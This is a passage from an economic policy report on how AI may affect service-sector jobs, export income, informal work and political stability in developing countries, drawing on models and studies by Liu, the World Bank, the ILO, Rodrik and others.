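| AI in high-skill services only | 6% | 43 | 5% | 86% | +2.4% |
| AI in all sectors | 7% | 46 | 5% | 86% | +19% |
| AI in all sectors and new products | About 9% | About 60 | 8% | About 80% | +28% |

Liu concludes that AI will do little for growth unless it spreads to every sector and leads to products that change people's preferences. If AI improves only high-skill services, the gain is small because these services are a small share of the economy, and that share shrinks as they get cheaper.

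The income figures are easy to misread because "real income" in the model is an index of how well off people are, which rises more slowly than the amount they can buy. In the second scenario, output per worker after 100 years is at least 49% higher in every sector than in the baseline, so people could have 49% more of everything, yet the index is only 19% higher. The gain in ordinary purchasing power is about 6% in the first scenario and 55% in the second. The 28% in the third is harder to interpret because the people being compared want different things.

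The headline numbers therefore understate how much AI raises living standards in this model, provided it reaches the sectors where most people work. The finding about jobs in high-skill services doesn't depend on how the index measures income.

### Slow productivity growth keeps jobs but limits income

Once nearly everyone works in low-skill services, that sector's share of employment can hardly grow any further. Setting its growth to zero in the equation above gives the economy's long-run growth rate:

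long-run growth in real income = (1 − σ) × τ ÷ (ε − σ)

Here τ is the yearly growth in output per worker in low-skill services, and ε is the value for the same sector. With σ at 0.5, ε at 1.8 and τ at 1%, the index grows by 0.38% a year in the long run. If AI raises τ to 1.4%, the index grows by 0.54% a year. The amount people can buy would grow by about 1% a year in the first case and 1.4% in the second. On either measure, growth is 40% faster with the higher τ.

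The formula doesn't include productivity in high-skill services, so a country with the world's best software industry could still grow, in the long run, only as fast as productivity rose in its shops, schools and restaurants.

Low-skill services need so many workers partly because their productivity improves slowly. Suppose real income grows by 1% a year. If output per worker in these services also grows by 1%, their share of employment rises by 0.8% a year. If it grows by 1.4%, their share rises by only 0.6%. A government that wants these services to take in displaced workers quickly therefore has some reason to want them to stay inefficient, even though they need to improve for incomes to rise.

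In the model, higher productivity also makes people richer, and they spend most of the extra income on the same services. As a result, low-skill services employ a larger share of the workforce in the second scenario than in the baseline, even though their productivity grew faster. This result depends on AI making workers more productive. If software replaced shop assistants and call-center agents instead, demand could grow just as much without bringing the jobs back.

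### How a small country can lose the sector

In a large country, or one that trades little, AI lowers the price of high-skill services at home, so customers buy more of them. A small country has to accept world prices, so it can lose the whole sector if AI makes these services cheaper elsewhere.

Suppose a worker in a small country can, in a day, either harvest ten sacks of grain or prepare five sets of accounts for foreign clients. Each set sells for the price of 2.5 sacks, so an accountant earns the equivalent of 12.5 sacks a day and the country exports accounting.

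AI then doubles what accountants in other countries can do, and the world price halves to 1.25 sacks. An accountant in the small country who works as before earns only 6.25 sacks a day and would earn more on a farm. The country stops doing accounting and buys it from abroad.

The country would keep the sector only if its accountants prepared more than eight sets a day, because eight sets at 1.25 sacks each earn exactly as much as farming. They would have to improve by more than 60%, compared with the 100% improvement of their foreign rivals. A country that adopts AI late can therefore keep the sector without matching the leaders, as long as it improves enough to make up for the lower price. Liu warns that a country that loses manufacturing in the same way will be left exporting commodities, with jobs only in farming and low-skill services.

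A country that never exported services can gain from the same change, because the software and advice it imports get cheaper. In Liu's simulation, which does not include AI, a farm exporter eventually gets poorer because its farm productivity grows too slowly to keep up with the rising price of imports. AI could push more countries into depending on commodities, but it would also slow the rise in the price of the services they import.

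The model also makes the loss more sudden than it would be in practice, because it has no trade costs and assumes accountants won't work for less than farmers earn. If accountants took a pay cut or the currency fell in value, some of the exports would survive, but the country would earn less from them.

### How far to trust the model

Liu's model can't show unemployment because everyone in it has a job. It can't show people being pushed into worse jobs either, because all workers earn the same wage, so a programmer who becomes a shop assistant takes no pay cut. Liu's warnings about underemployment among young people may well be right, but they rest on evidence about real labor markets, where pay differs greatly between these sectors.

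The model also has no capital, so AI can only raise workers' output, not take over their jobs. An increase in productivity growth from 2% to 3% a year is modest, given how quickly AI systems have improved since Liu's paper came out in 2024. If productivity growth rose to 6%, high-skill services would gain workers only while real income grew by more than 2.7% a year.

Liu's low-skill services sector, which takes in the displaced workers, includes administrative support, transport, warehousing and retail. The 83% of workers who end up there therefore include call-center agents, drivers and warehouse staff, and AI is already affecting many of these jobs. The model tests how AI affects banks and software companies, but it is much less informative about whether the rest of the service sector can keep absorbing workers.

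The baseline also underestimates employment in high-skill services, which peaks at 8% of workers in the simulation but is already 13–20% in rich countries. Part of the difference comes from exports. In a version of the simulation where a large country exports more of these services each year, the share reaches 12.1% after 100 years and is still rising. Another part comes from sales between businesses, which the model leaves out even though they are a large part of the market for software, accounting and legal work.

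There is little evidence that the high-skill share of employment eventually falls as countries get richer. Liu presents one chart in which the share rises and then falls with income. But in two of Liu's regressions, which adjust for population and use the logarithm of income, the share keeps rising with income above about $350 per person. Liu acknowledges that the predicted decline has not fully appeared yet, but expects it to as digital technology spreads.

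The prediction also depends heavily on σ. Duernecker and colleagues estimate that σ is about 1.03 between services with fast and slow productivity growth in the United States. If that value also applied between high-skill and low-skill services, faster productivity growth in one would hardly move any workers to the other. High-skill services' share of employment could still fall because people spend more of their extra income on health care and education, but AI would do little to speed up that decline.

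The model is more robust to uncertainty about ε. Economists find it hard to measure how demand for high-skill services rises with income, since businesses buy most of them. But if the other values are right, high-skill services will eventually lose share to low-skill services unless ε is above 3.1, instead of 1.6. A smaller error would change when their share starts to decline and how high it peaks.

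The model gives good reason to think that high-skill services won't become a mass employer in poorer countries. It is much weaker evidence that AI will shrink these services by any particular amount or by any particular date.

### Lost export income

If high-skill services employ at most 3% of Indian and Filipino workers, automating those services with AI can't directly displace many people there. A country could lose more from jobs it never creates and from a fall in the export income that the rest of its economy depends on.

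According to the World Bank's report, finance, professional services, and information and communication provided only 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Workers in such industries spend their pay in local shops and restaurants, and foreign currency from exports pays for imports such as fuel and machinery.

This income can fall without any layoffs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), according to Liu's summary, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that AI could erode developing countries' advantage in labor costs and so worsen their terms of trade, meaning the price of their exports relative to the price of their imports.

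Suppose a country exports a million hours of office work at $10 an hour and spends the $10 million on 10,000 machines at $1,000 each. If competition from software cuts the price of its work to $6 an hour, it can buy only 6,000 machines, even if everyone keeps their job and works the same hours. To buy 10,000, it would have to sell 67% more hours.

AI can also weaken the advantage of low wages abroad while people still do part of the work. For example, if a task takes four hours and wages are $20 an hour in the client's country and $4 abroad, sending it abroad saves $64 in wages. If managing a distant supplier costs $30, the client saves $34 overall. But once AI does three of the four hours, sending the last one abroad saves only $16 in wages, which is less than the cost of managing the supplier. The client then brings the work home, even though wages abroad haven't changed.

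Job advertisements in South Asia give some support to this idea. The World Bank found that moving from a fairly low to a fairly high level of AI exposure was associated with a 1.6% drop in advertisements after ChatGPT's release. The drop was larger at companies with more international links than at purely local ones. Companies that operate in several countries can move work more easily and may also adopt AI sooner, and either could explain the difference.

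### Fewer exposed jobs, but often good ones

Most work in poorer countries is out of reach for a language model. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) summarizes its estimates:

| Share of existing jobs | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive with AI | 18.7% | 16.2% |

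On these numbers, developing countries face less than a third of the risk and could get nearly as much of the benefit. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes an analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, which also found the lowest exposure in low-income countries, partly because more people there do manual work or deal with others face to face.

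*Disruption without Dividend*, an ILO working paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), argues that these averages are too reassuring. It estimates exposure to AI in 135 countries and, where data were available, checks whether the exposed workers have internet access. Even in poor countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have access because they work in offices, but many of those who could use AI to do their jobs better lack it. Only 4.3% of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. AI could therefore harm poorer countries sooner than it benefits them.

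The jobs at risk are also among the best available. Across all workers, exposure to AI in low-income countries is about half as high as in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller among college graduates, at 32.5% in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. Of graduates with jobs in low-income countries, 13.2% do work that AI could automate, and 72% of those have internet access.

Clerical jobs, an entry-level route into secure work, are the most exposed to automation. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries automate this work before it has employed many people. The logic is the same as in premature deindustrialization, but it applies to lower-level office work than the professions Liu discusses.

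Measures of exposure may also overstate what AI can do in these jobs. Surveys from 46 countries show that workers in developing countries do less analysis and more manual work than people with the same job title in rich countries. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that standard measures exaggerate AI's effect in poorer countries. For example, an office clerk who spends half the day carrying paper files between departments is harder to replace with a chatbot, at least until the office digitizes its files.

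So far, measured job losses in poorer countries are small overall but concentrated. The World Bank examined job advertisements from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. It found a clear fall in advertisements for work that AI can easily replace in high-income countries, but no statistically significant fall elsewhere. In South Asia, however, monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and easily replaced by it. Online advertisements leave out most informal jobs, so they are a better measure of graduates' prospects than of the labor market as a whole.

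### How AI could help poorer countries compete

The same technology could also bring more office work to poorer countries. In several experiments, AI helped weaker or less experienced workers most, as it did in the call-center study described earlier. If an accountant in Nairobi can use AI to match the quality of a London accountant's work, Nairobi's lower wages become a stronger reason to hire there.

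AI can also make a distant supplier easier to manage by translating messages, explaining foreign rules and checking work before delivery. In the four-hour task example, the client brought the work home because doing the last hour abroad saved $16 in wages but cost $30 to manage. If AI cuts the management cost to $10, sending that hour abroad saves $6 and the job stays there. Whether AI helps or hurts service exporters therefore depends on whether the hours of human work in each task fall faster than the cost of buying that work from another country.

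The second effect can outweigh the first for a while, because lower management costs can keep a task abroad as long as it needs some human hours. Once it needs none, low wages are no longer an advantage. Liu similarly expects AI to produce a new but temporary wave of outsourcing that creates a limited number of jobs, and therefore urges developing countries to adopt AI quickly.

Companies in developing countries have already started using AI. A World Bank survey of firms with at least five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand found that about 20% had recently used an AI chatbot in their work, compared with 34% in the United States. The gap is proportionally wider for AI agents and automated workflows, at 10% compared with 24%. These more advanced uses probably matter more for competing with foreign suppliers that have automated much of their work.

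The tools don't help everyone who has access to them. When small business owners in Kenya got an AI business adviser, those who had been doing well improved, but those who had been struggling did worse. The World Bank reports that the weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones asked for more specific suggestions. These results are the reverse of those in the call center, where the assistant dealt with a narrow set of problems. A country's exporters may gain more from tools built for a particular job than from general chatbots.

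Rich countries are still likely to gain more at first. Under the World Bank's most optimistic assumptions, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. These estimates assume that current differences in adoption persist, so faster adoption in poorer countries would narrow the gap. Even the smaller gain of 0.8 percentage points a year would leave a poor country's economy about 8% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be, whether or not the country became a major exporter of services.

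## Local services and informal work in developing economies

Most workers in developing countries farm, drive, cook, clean or sell things to people nearby, rather than producing exports or working in offices. Whether displaced workers can find comparable pay in other sectors therefore depends largely on whether these local jobs can become more productive while still absorbing more people.

### The jobs most people will have

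In the IMF's *Rethinking Development*, Gordon Hanson, Dani Rodrik and Rohan Sandhu of Harvard project what work people in developing countries will do in 2036. They extend current trends in population, schooling, trade and industry, and leave out China because of its head start in manufacturing. The table shows the percentage of workers in each group (totals differ slightly because of rounding).

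| | Exposed to trade or offshoring | Sheltered from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job needs college | 3.3% | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| Job doesn't need college | 20.6% | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| Total | 23.9% | 76.1% | 100% |

College-level export jobs, such as software development, employ 3.3% of workers. Another 9.8% are in the group that includes teachers and nurses, and 20.6% are in the group that includes garment workers and call-center agents. The remaining 66.3% includes street vendors, shopkeepers, drivers, restaurant staff and subsistence farmers. If a country doubled its college-level export jobs, they would employ only another 3.3% of its workers. Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu conclude that neither universities nor export factories can provide good jobs for most people, so the main task is to raise productivity in the largest group.

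The projection is rough, and the trends it extends don't include AI. If AI shrinks call centers, even more people may end up in sheltered work. The 66.3% figure overstates the size of local services because it includes subsistence farmers, many of whom will want service jobs themselves.

Many governments still hope factories will provide jobs. In the same IMF magazine, Duvvuri Subbarao, a former governor of India's central bank, argues that India should move farm workers faster into labor-intensive manufacturing and modern services.

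### Why Rodrik changed his mind

In *Can services drive developing country growth?* (2014), Rodrik gave two reasons to doubt that services could replace manufacturing. Exportable services require skills that most workers in developing countries lack. Productivity gains in local services tend to be self-limiting, because firms can sell their extra output only at home.

A small country that doubles its output of T-shirts can sell them abroad at about the same price. But suppose a town's barbers learn to cut hair twice as fast and the price of a haircut halves. If customers then buy 40% more haircuts, the town needs 30% fewer barbers. The barbers would do better if farmers, cooks and shopkeepers also doubled their output, because their customers would be richer. Rodrik therefore thought that growth through local services required progress across the whole economy at once, which depends on slow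 improvements in schooling and institutions.

By 2026 Rodrik was urging governments to focus on those same services. He explains in *Social Europe* that he came to doubt manufacturing because it no longer worked as it had in East Asia. Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since 1994, but its economy has done badly. In Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India and even Vietnam, manufacturing employment and productivity now move in opposite directions, because new jobs are mostly in small, informal businesses. In his slides *Towards a New Growth Model* (2026), Rodrik reports that China's factories employ 31 million fewer people than in 2011, but he doesn't expect those jobs to move to other countries.

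This is a case against relying on factories, but it doesn't answer his earlier doubts about services. He changed his view of services because of evidence that shops, restaurants and similar businesses can become much more productive. He still expects slower growth than industrialization once brought, as he argued in 2014, though he thinks more people could share in it.

### Evidence that local services can improve

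Services can expand because people get richer from other work, or because the services themselves become more productive and make people richer. In *Growing Like India* (2021), Fan, Peters and Zilibotti used Indian household data and an economic model to separate these two causes. They found that productivity growth in local consumer services, such as retail and restaurants, was an important cause of rising living standards between 1987 and 2011, so India's growth did not come only from software exports.

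Most of the benefit went to well-off people in cities. If local services become 20% cheaper, a household that spends 30% of its budget on them saves 6% of its budget, while one that spends 5% saves 1%. Villagers also can't easily use a better restaurant or shop in a distant city. In later work, Peters and colleagues treat as open questions whether this kind of growth inevitably favors rich city dwellers and whether it can keep raising living standards.

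Rodrik also cites a 2025 IMF report which found that an additional worker now adds more to output in India's services than in its manufacturing. If so, moving a worker from a factory to a service job would raise national income. But Indian services include software and finance, so the finding doesn't show that another shopkeeper would add more than another factory worker.

His figures for the United States are more detailed. They show average yearly growth in labor productivity from 2000 to 2024.

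| Industry | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 4.4% |
| Restaurants and other food service | 3.0% |
| Retail trade | 2.9% |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 2.1% |
| Manufacturing | 0.2% |

At 3% a year, productivity doubles in about 24 years. The restaurant figure is surprising because Duernecker and colleagues found that productivity in American restaurants and bars fell by 0.5% a year between 1947 and 2019. The two sources cover different periods and probably measure productivity differently, since Duernecker and colleagues subtract purchased inputs. If a restaurant starts buying chopped vegetables, its staff can serve more meals per hour, but some of the work has moved to a supplier. The evidence for retail is stronger, since both sources show productivity growing by more than 2% a year.

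Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) offer an explanation for such gains in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*. They argue that new technologies cost a lot to set up but then make each sale cheaper. Suppose a scheduling system costs $10 million a year and saves $1 per meal. A restaurant that sells 100,000 meals a year would save only $100,000, but a chain with 200 such restaurants would save $20 million. The chain therefore has a reason to keep opening branches. They find that leading American service firms grew mainly by entering new towns and cities. These firms' national market share rose, but local markets became less concentrated because residents had more firms to choose from.

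Colombia's discount supermarkets are the best example in Latin America. According to slides by Rodrik (2026), the chain D1 has 26,000 formal jobs and its rival Ara has 19,000 workers. Both chains buy mostly from Colombian suppliers, so their growth can also create jobs on farms and in factories. A 2024 study by Delgado-Prieto, Otero-Cortés and Calderón found that new discount stores raised local formal employment in retail, manufacturing and agriculture, with no statistically detectable effect on informal employment.

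The two chains together employ about 0.2% of Colombia's workers, so they have room to grow but are still a small part of the labor market. Brazil's food delivery platform iFood reaches many more businesses, offering 400,000 restaurants financial services, logistics and market analysis as well as deliveries. But the range of services doesn't show how much more these restaurants earn or how many people they hire.

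### Would better shops employ fewer people?

Suppose 100 small shopkeepers in a district each serve 20 customers a day. They could serve more, but there aren't enough customers. A supermarket whose employees each serve 65 customers a day would need about 31 people to serve all 2,000. Those 31 would probably have better jobs than before, but the other 69 shopkeepers would need new work.

The supermarket's lower prices leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, and its orders create work for suppliers. These gains make up for the lost shops only if demand grows faster than productivity, the condition for employment growth explained earlier.

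The income elasticities from Comin and colleagues give a rough estimate of how fast incomes must grow for service jobs to keep up with population. If service productivity rises by 3% a year, income per person must grow by more than about 2.3% a year in a country with Tanzania's elasticity of 1.29, and by more than about 2.9% with the Dutch elasticity of 1.04. Falling prices would add some demand and lower both thresholds. If Tanzania's income per person grew by 5% a year, service jobs per person would rise by about 3.5% a year, but if it grew by only 1%, they would fall by about 1.7%.

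The objection is weakest in poor countries that are growing fast and strongest in countries that have stagnated. Productivity gains in services can themselves raise incomes, as they seem to have done in India, but a government can't count on this if only a few shops improve.

Evidence from the United States is fairly encouraging. *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, a Becker Friedman Institute summary of Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's research, reports that leading firms had fewer workers per site as they expanded, but that total employment rose substantially in industries where these firms gained market share, even among smaller firms. This doesn't prove that the leading firms created the jobs, because growing demand could have both attracted them and raised employment.

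Official American projections for 2024–34, which Rodrik includes in his slides, are more mixed.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 | Median yearly pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.35 million | +17.0% | $34,900 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.76 million | +8.5% | $37,090 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.80 million | +6.1% | $30,480 |
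| Retail salespeople | 3.94 million | −0.5% | $34,580 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.81 million | −5.5% | $42,830 |
| Cashiers | 3.16 million | −9.9% | $31,190 |

Salespeople, cashiers and stockers together lose about 98,000 jobs, or 1%, so retail employment roughly holds steady but doesn't absorb many newcomers. Care adds 740,000 jobs, but a customer service representative who becomes a care aide would take a pay cut of about 19% at these medians.

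The Colombian study bears more directly on poorer countries. The researchers found no decline in informal employment near discount stores. We would expect one if the stores had driven many small shopkeepers out of business. The researchers may have missed a small decline, and shopkeepers who stayed open could still have lost income.

Workers can also miss out on the gains even when employment holds up. Rodrik warns that large chains and platforms may use their market power to keep the gains for themselves. He notes that American Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers haven't had major improvements in pay and conditions. He favors competition policy, regulation and a stronger voice for workers. These measures would affect who gets the gains, but the number of jobs would still depend mostly on demand.

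### Help for small firms and training for workers

Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu want governments to address both the supply of workers and the demand for them. To raise demand, governments would help small firms directly and persuade large ones to develop local suppliers. *Servicing Development* (Rodrik and Sandhu, 2025) reviews programs of both kinds. Rodrik's examples include a business plan competition in Nigeria, a scheme in Bogotá that shortened the supply chain for street vendors, and software for community health workers in India.

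The Center for Global Development is much less optimistic, pointing out that decades of support for tiny businesses have "produced little at scale". Many owners of informal firms have little education, and the firms rarely become formal even when registration gets cheaper. According to the IMF article, most existing programs don't target productivity, but carefully targeted management training, marketing help and technology can raise both productivity and employment.

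Both views could be right. A good program may help the few owners who want to expand while doing little for the many who run a stall because they couldn't find a job. If so, governments should look for firms that could hire people and find other ways to help the other owners.

The second part of the plan is vocational schooling, since most young people in these countries will go straight from secondary school to work. Hanson (2026), in *Workforce Development for the Developing World*, finds that the three- to six-month courses governments often fund tend not to work. American nonprofits developed a better model in the late 1990s. They screened applicants, trained them for 18 to 24 months in skills that growing local industries needed, and helped them find jobs. In randomized trials, programs like these raised hourly wages by 15–30%, and the gains lasted up to five years.

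Similar programs often did worse when they expanded, or when governments or other nonprofits ran them. This is a serious problem for countries that need to train millions of people. Hanson therefore wants governments to test different training providers as well as different courses, and to link school records to earnings records to see which ones work.

Governments still know little about which students would benefit from vocational training, as Mexico shows. About 65% of its upper secondary students were on the general academic track in 2023, but only 23% of people aged 25–34 had a bachelor's degree in 2020. More students might do better on a vocational track, but Hanson says there is little evidence on which students would earn more on which track. Training also doesn't create demand for the workers it produces. If a town needs 50 electricians, training 200 will leave most of them doing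 something else, so the plan also has to help firms grow.

### Why exports still matter

The Policy Center for the New South's *Can Services Replace Manufacturing in Developing Economies?* (2026) argues that more shops and restaurants can provide jobs but can't transform an economy. It argues that only exported knowledge services, such as software and professional services, have the strong productivity growth and foreign links that manufacturing had. Such services helped Ireland, Singapore and Estonia catch up with richer countries.

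But the same article reports that these services employ barely 1.5% of Morocco's workers, and that even India has struggled to spread their gains to the rest of its economy. It also says AI is already automating much of this work. American retail and wholesale data show that local services can have strong productivity growth. In Liu's model, long-run growth depends on productivity in low-skill services.

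The objection is right about foreign currency. Restaurants that serve local people don't earn any, so a poor country also needs some successful exporters to pay for its imports, even if they employ few people. These exporters could be farms, mines, factories, hotels for foreign tourists or software firms.

### AI tools for street vendors

Another objection is that Rodrik underestimates what AI could do for people with little schooling. Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, argues that cheap tools in local languages can raise the productivity of vendors, shop workers and small farmers without moving them into larger firms. He says a vegetable vendor can double her earnings in 18 months and a small farmer can produce 30% more with a digital adviser, but he gives no source for either figure.

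Better demand forecasts could plausibly double a vendor's earnings, because her margins are thin. Suppose she buys 50 kilos of vegetables at $1 each, sells 40 kilos at $1.50 and throws the rest away. She earns $10. If an app helps her predict demand so that she buys only 42 kilos, she earns $18 from the same sales. Every vendor in the market could make this gain at once without any of them losing their job. Farmers would sell less, though, and higher earnings might attract more vendors, who would compete for the same customers.

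This makes the tools a promising answer to the objection about jobs, since they could raise incomes without reducing the number of workers needed. In his slides, Rodrik also lists AI tools for small businesses among useful policies, and suggests that AI could give more workers skills they now lack. But in the Kenyan trial described earlier, an AI adviser helped successful business owners and harmed struggling ones, which is a reason to test such tools before relying on them. Venkatesan himself warns that platforms could take the gains through high fees.

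His argument about factories is weaker. He describes a garment factory that needs 50 workers with AI instead of 500, and expects growth in supply and distribution to provide work for the other 450. The factory would have to make ten times as many clothes to keep all 500 workers itself. Jobs elsewhere might make up some of the difference, but he offers no evidence of how many there would be.

### When people fall back on informal work

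Informal workers are less exposed to AI than formal ones because they do less office work and use less technology. The ILO and World Bank estimated that 2–5% of all jobs in Latin America are at serious risk of automation by generative AI. A street vendor may therefore face more risk from people who lose formal jobs and set up stalls nearby than from AI automating her own work.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this process in a typical Latin American economy where half of workers are informal. Formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI to produce tradable goods. Informal firms produce for local customers using only labor, and each additional worker adds less output than the last. Workers can move freely between the two and earn the same wage in both.

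With the model's values, a 10% rise in the number of informal workers lowers informal pay by about 9% if spending on formal goods stays the same. This is close to the earlier example with a labor demand elasticity of 1, where the newcomers' wages came entirely out of other workers' pay.

Cheaper AI can replace workers in formal firms, but it also cuts the firms' costs and lets them produce more. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, meaning how easily firms can use one in place of the other. When this elasticity is high, AI mostly replaces workers, and some move into informal work. When it is low, AI and workers are complements, and formal firms hire more people.

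This table shows the simulated effects of a 1% fall in the price of imported AI. Each figure is the sum, in thousandths, of the changes in the 20 quarters after the price falls.

| | AI replaces workers (σ = 1.5) | AI complements workers (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

These effects are tiny. If we treat them as proportional changes, a country with 10 million formal and 10 million informal workers would on average have about 50 fewer formal jobs and 250–300 more informal ones when AI replaces workers, and about 450 more formal jobs and 550–650 more informal ones when AI complements them.

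In these results, informal employment rises in both cases, and more when AI complements workers. As formal firms grow, people have more money to spend on meals, repairs and other local services, so informal businesses need more workers too. Higher wages also lead people to work more hours, which allows both sectors to expand.

The same extra spending explains why wages rise even when AI replaces workers. It also means that formal employment falls only if AI is a fairly close substitute for workers. In the main version of the model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, has to be above about 1.35. If households readily switch between formal and informal products, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If they want the two in nearly fixed proportions, formal employment can fall at lower values of σ. Nobody has directly estimated σ for Latin America, so we don't know whether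 it is high enough for formal employment to fall there.

The model is more useful for explaining how workers might move than for predicting how many will. It assumes that the price of AI drops by 1% and then gradually returns to normal, whereas actual AI prices have fallen much further and may stay low. Multiplying the results by 50 to estimate the effects of a 50% fall would be unreliable, because the calculation is an approximation for small changes.

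The model also has no unemployment and treats the population as a single household that does both kinds of work. In the model, a displaced clerk who becomes a street vendor therefore keeps the same wage, so it can't show who gains or loses. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating formal households from informal ones that have no savings. That version might show much greater harm even if the same number of people moved.

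### What unemployment figures miss

People who turn to informal work, like the insurance clerk who opened a snack stall, don't appear in the unemployment figures, so those figures can hide a lot of harm. For example, in an economy of 100 people, automation removes six formal jobs. Five of the six people turn to informal work and one becomes unemployed, while customers spend the same total on informal services as before.

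| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal workers | 48 | 42 |
| Informal workers | 48 | 53 |
| Unemployed people | 4 | 5 |
| Daily pay in formal work | $20 | $20 |
| Daily pay in informal work | $8.00 | $7.25 |
| Total daily earnings | $1,344 | $1,224 |

Unemployment rises by one percentage point, but total earnings fall by 9%. The six people who lost formal jobs bear most of the loss. The 48 existing informal workers also lose 9% of their pay, although AI did none of their work.

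Counting informal workers helps detect displacement by AI, but it isn't enough, because in the Montes-Rojas model informal employment also grows when the economy is doing well. Earnings can help distinguish displacement from growth. If more people are selling food on the street and each earns less, they probably had few other choices. If each earns more, customers are probably spending more. National surveys would therefore need to track what informal workers earn and, ideally, what they did before.

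### Benefits that don't depend on a formal job

People who move into informal work usually lose their health coverage and pension as well as part of their pay. Unemployment insurance normally covers only formal workers, as Montes-Rojas and colleagues point out, so it can miss many of the people who need it.

The Center for Global Development proposes separating health coverage, pensions and unemployment support from formal jobs and paying for them through general taxes. This could also increase formal hiring. Suppose a worker would bring a small hotel $500 a month, and the wage is $400. If the hotel must also pay contributions of 30% of the wage, the worker costs $520, so the hotel either doesn't hire or hires off the books. If general taxes cover the benefits, the worker costs $400, so it is worth hiring them formally.

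If a government gives free benefits to informal workers but keeps charging formal employers for similar ones, it gives people another reason to stay informal. It also has to find the money elsewhere, which is hard in countries where most businesses pay little tax.

Politics is another obstacle because public-sector unions, formal workers who have paid contributions for years, and the agencies that run the current system stand to lose. The informal workers who would gain are more numerous but poorly organized. Some countries have still made progress. Brazil's Bolsa Família pays cash to poor families whether or not they have formal jobs, and Rwanda has near-universal health insurance organized through communities.

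Portable benefits would reduce the harm to a clerk who lost her job, whether the cause was AI, a recession or a foreign competitor, though they wouldn't restore her old salary. They would also let her spend longer looking for a suitable job instead of taking the first work she could find.

### Care work abroad

Some workers could find better-paid local service jobs in another country. *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces* (Pritchett, 2026) projects that the richest countries will have fewer working-age people and more people over 65 in the coming decades. These countries will need more carers, and care work is relatively hard to automate.

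Migration rules strongly affect how many people can take these jobs. Since 2008, Japan has had agreements to bring in nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam, but only a few thousand have come. Candidates have to pass licensing exams in Japanese, and only about 7% of the nurses have passed, according to the Center for Global Development. In 2023–24, Germany lowered its language requirements for occupations with shortages and let some workers have their qualifications recognized later. It issued about 200,000 work visas in the first year, though not only for care.

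Even Germany's visa numbers are small compared with the need. The Center for Global Development estimates that developing countries will create about 800 million fewer jobs over the next decade than they need. At 200,000 visas a year, Germany would take in 2 million people in that time, or 0.25% of the shortfall. If 40 countries did the same, they would cover 10%. Migration can greatly improve the lives of those who go, but it can't replace job creation at home.

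Vocational schools could prepare more people to work abroad. Dempster and Ricou (2026), in *Linking Labor Mobility and Technical and Vocational Education and Training (TVET)*, suggest combining job training with language lessons and qualifications that employers abroad accept. One option is a separate "away track" for students who plan to emigrate. A former call-center agent in Manila might do well on this track, since she is used to dealing with people and may already speak good English. But if she spends two years learning German and training for care-home work in Germany, she risks the country tightening its visa rules before she finishes.

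## What job loss does to political stability

The remaining claim in the worry about AI and services is political: people shut out of good jobs will make their countries unstable.

A country is politically stable if people can disagree, protest and replace their leaders without widespread violence, and if governments gain and lose power by accepted rules. Discussions of AI and unrest often run together four outcomes:

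| Outcome | What researchers measure | Is it instability? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed votes | Vote shares, seats won, turnout | No, since elections exist for this |
| Distrust of institutions | Survey answers | Not in itself, though it may make people less willing to accept results they dislike |
| Protest or riot | Number of events, or people who say they took part | Riots are, peaceful protests usually aren't |
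| Breakdown of government | Coups, revolutions, civil wars | Yes |

The evidence that job loss matters is best for votes and weakest for breakdown.

### Robots, imports and votes

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. They compared 3,108 counties, measuring how much robot use had grown since 2011 in the industries that employed people in each area. A local slump could affect both robot use and votes, so for their preferred estimate they predicted each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1980.

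On this estimate, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose about 0.9 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. The average county swung to the Republicans by 5.9 points, so robots explain only a small part of the differences between counties. A simpler estimate that doesn't use the 1980 industries gives about 0.4 points.

Frey and colleagues also calculate that Trump would have lost Michigan if robot exposure had grown 10% less, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin too if it had hardly grown at all. Losing all three states would have made Hillary Clinton president. But Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points and the other two by less than 1 point each, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided the election. The calculation also assumes that robots affected the vote only through differences between places,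 which are all that comparing counties can measure.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for import competition from China. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, they extended the earlier comparison of more and less exposed areas from jobs to politics, and calculated that Trump would have lost the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. The election was so close that robots and imports could both have been necessary for Trump's win, but they can't each be the sole reason for it.

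The table shows how much more each outcome changed in places at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in those at the 25th.

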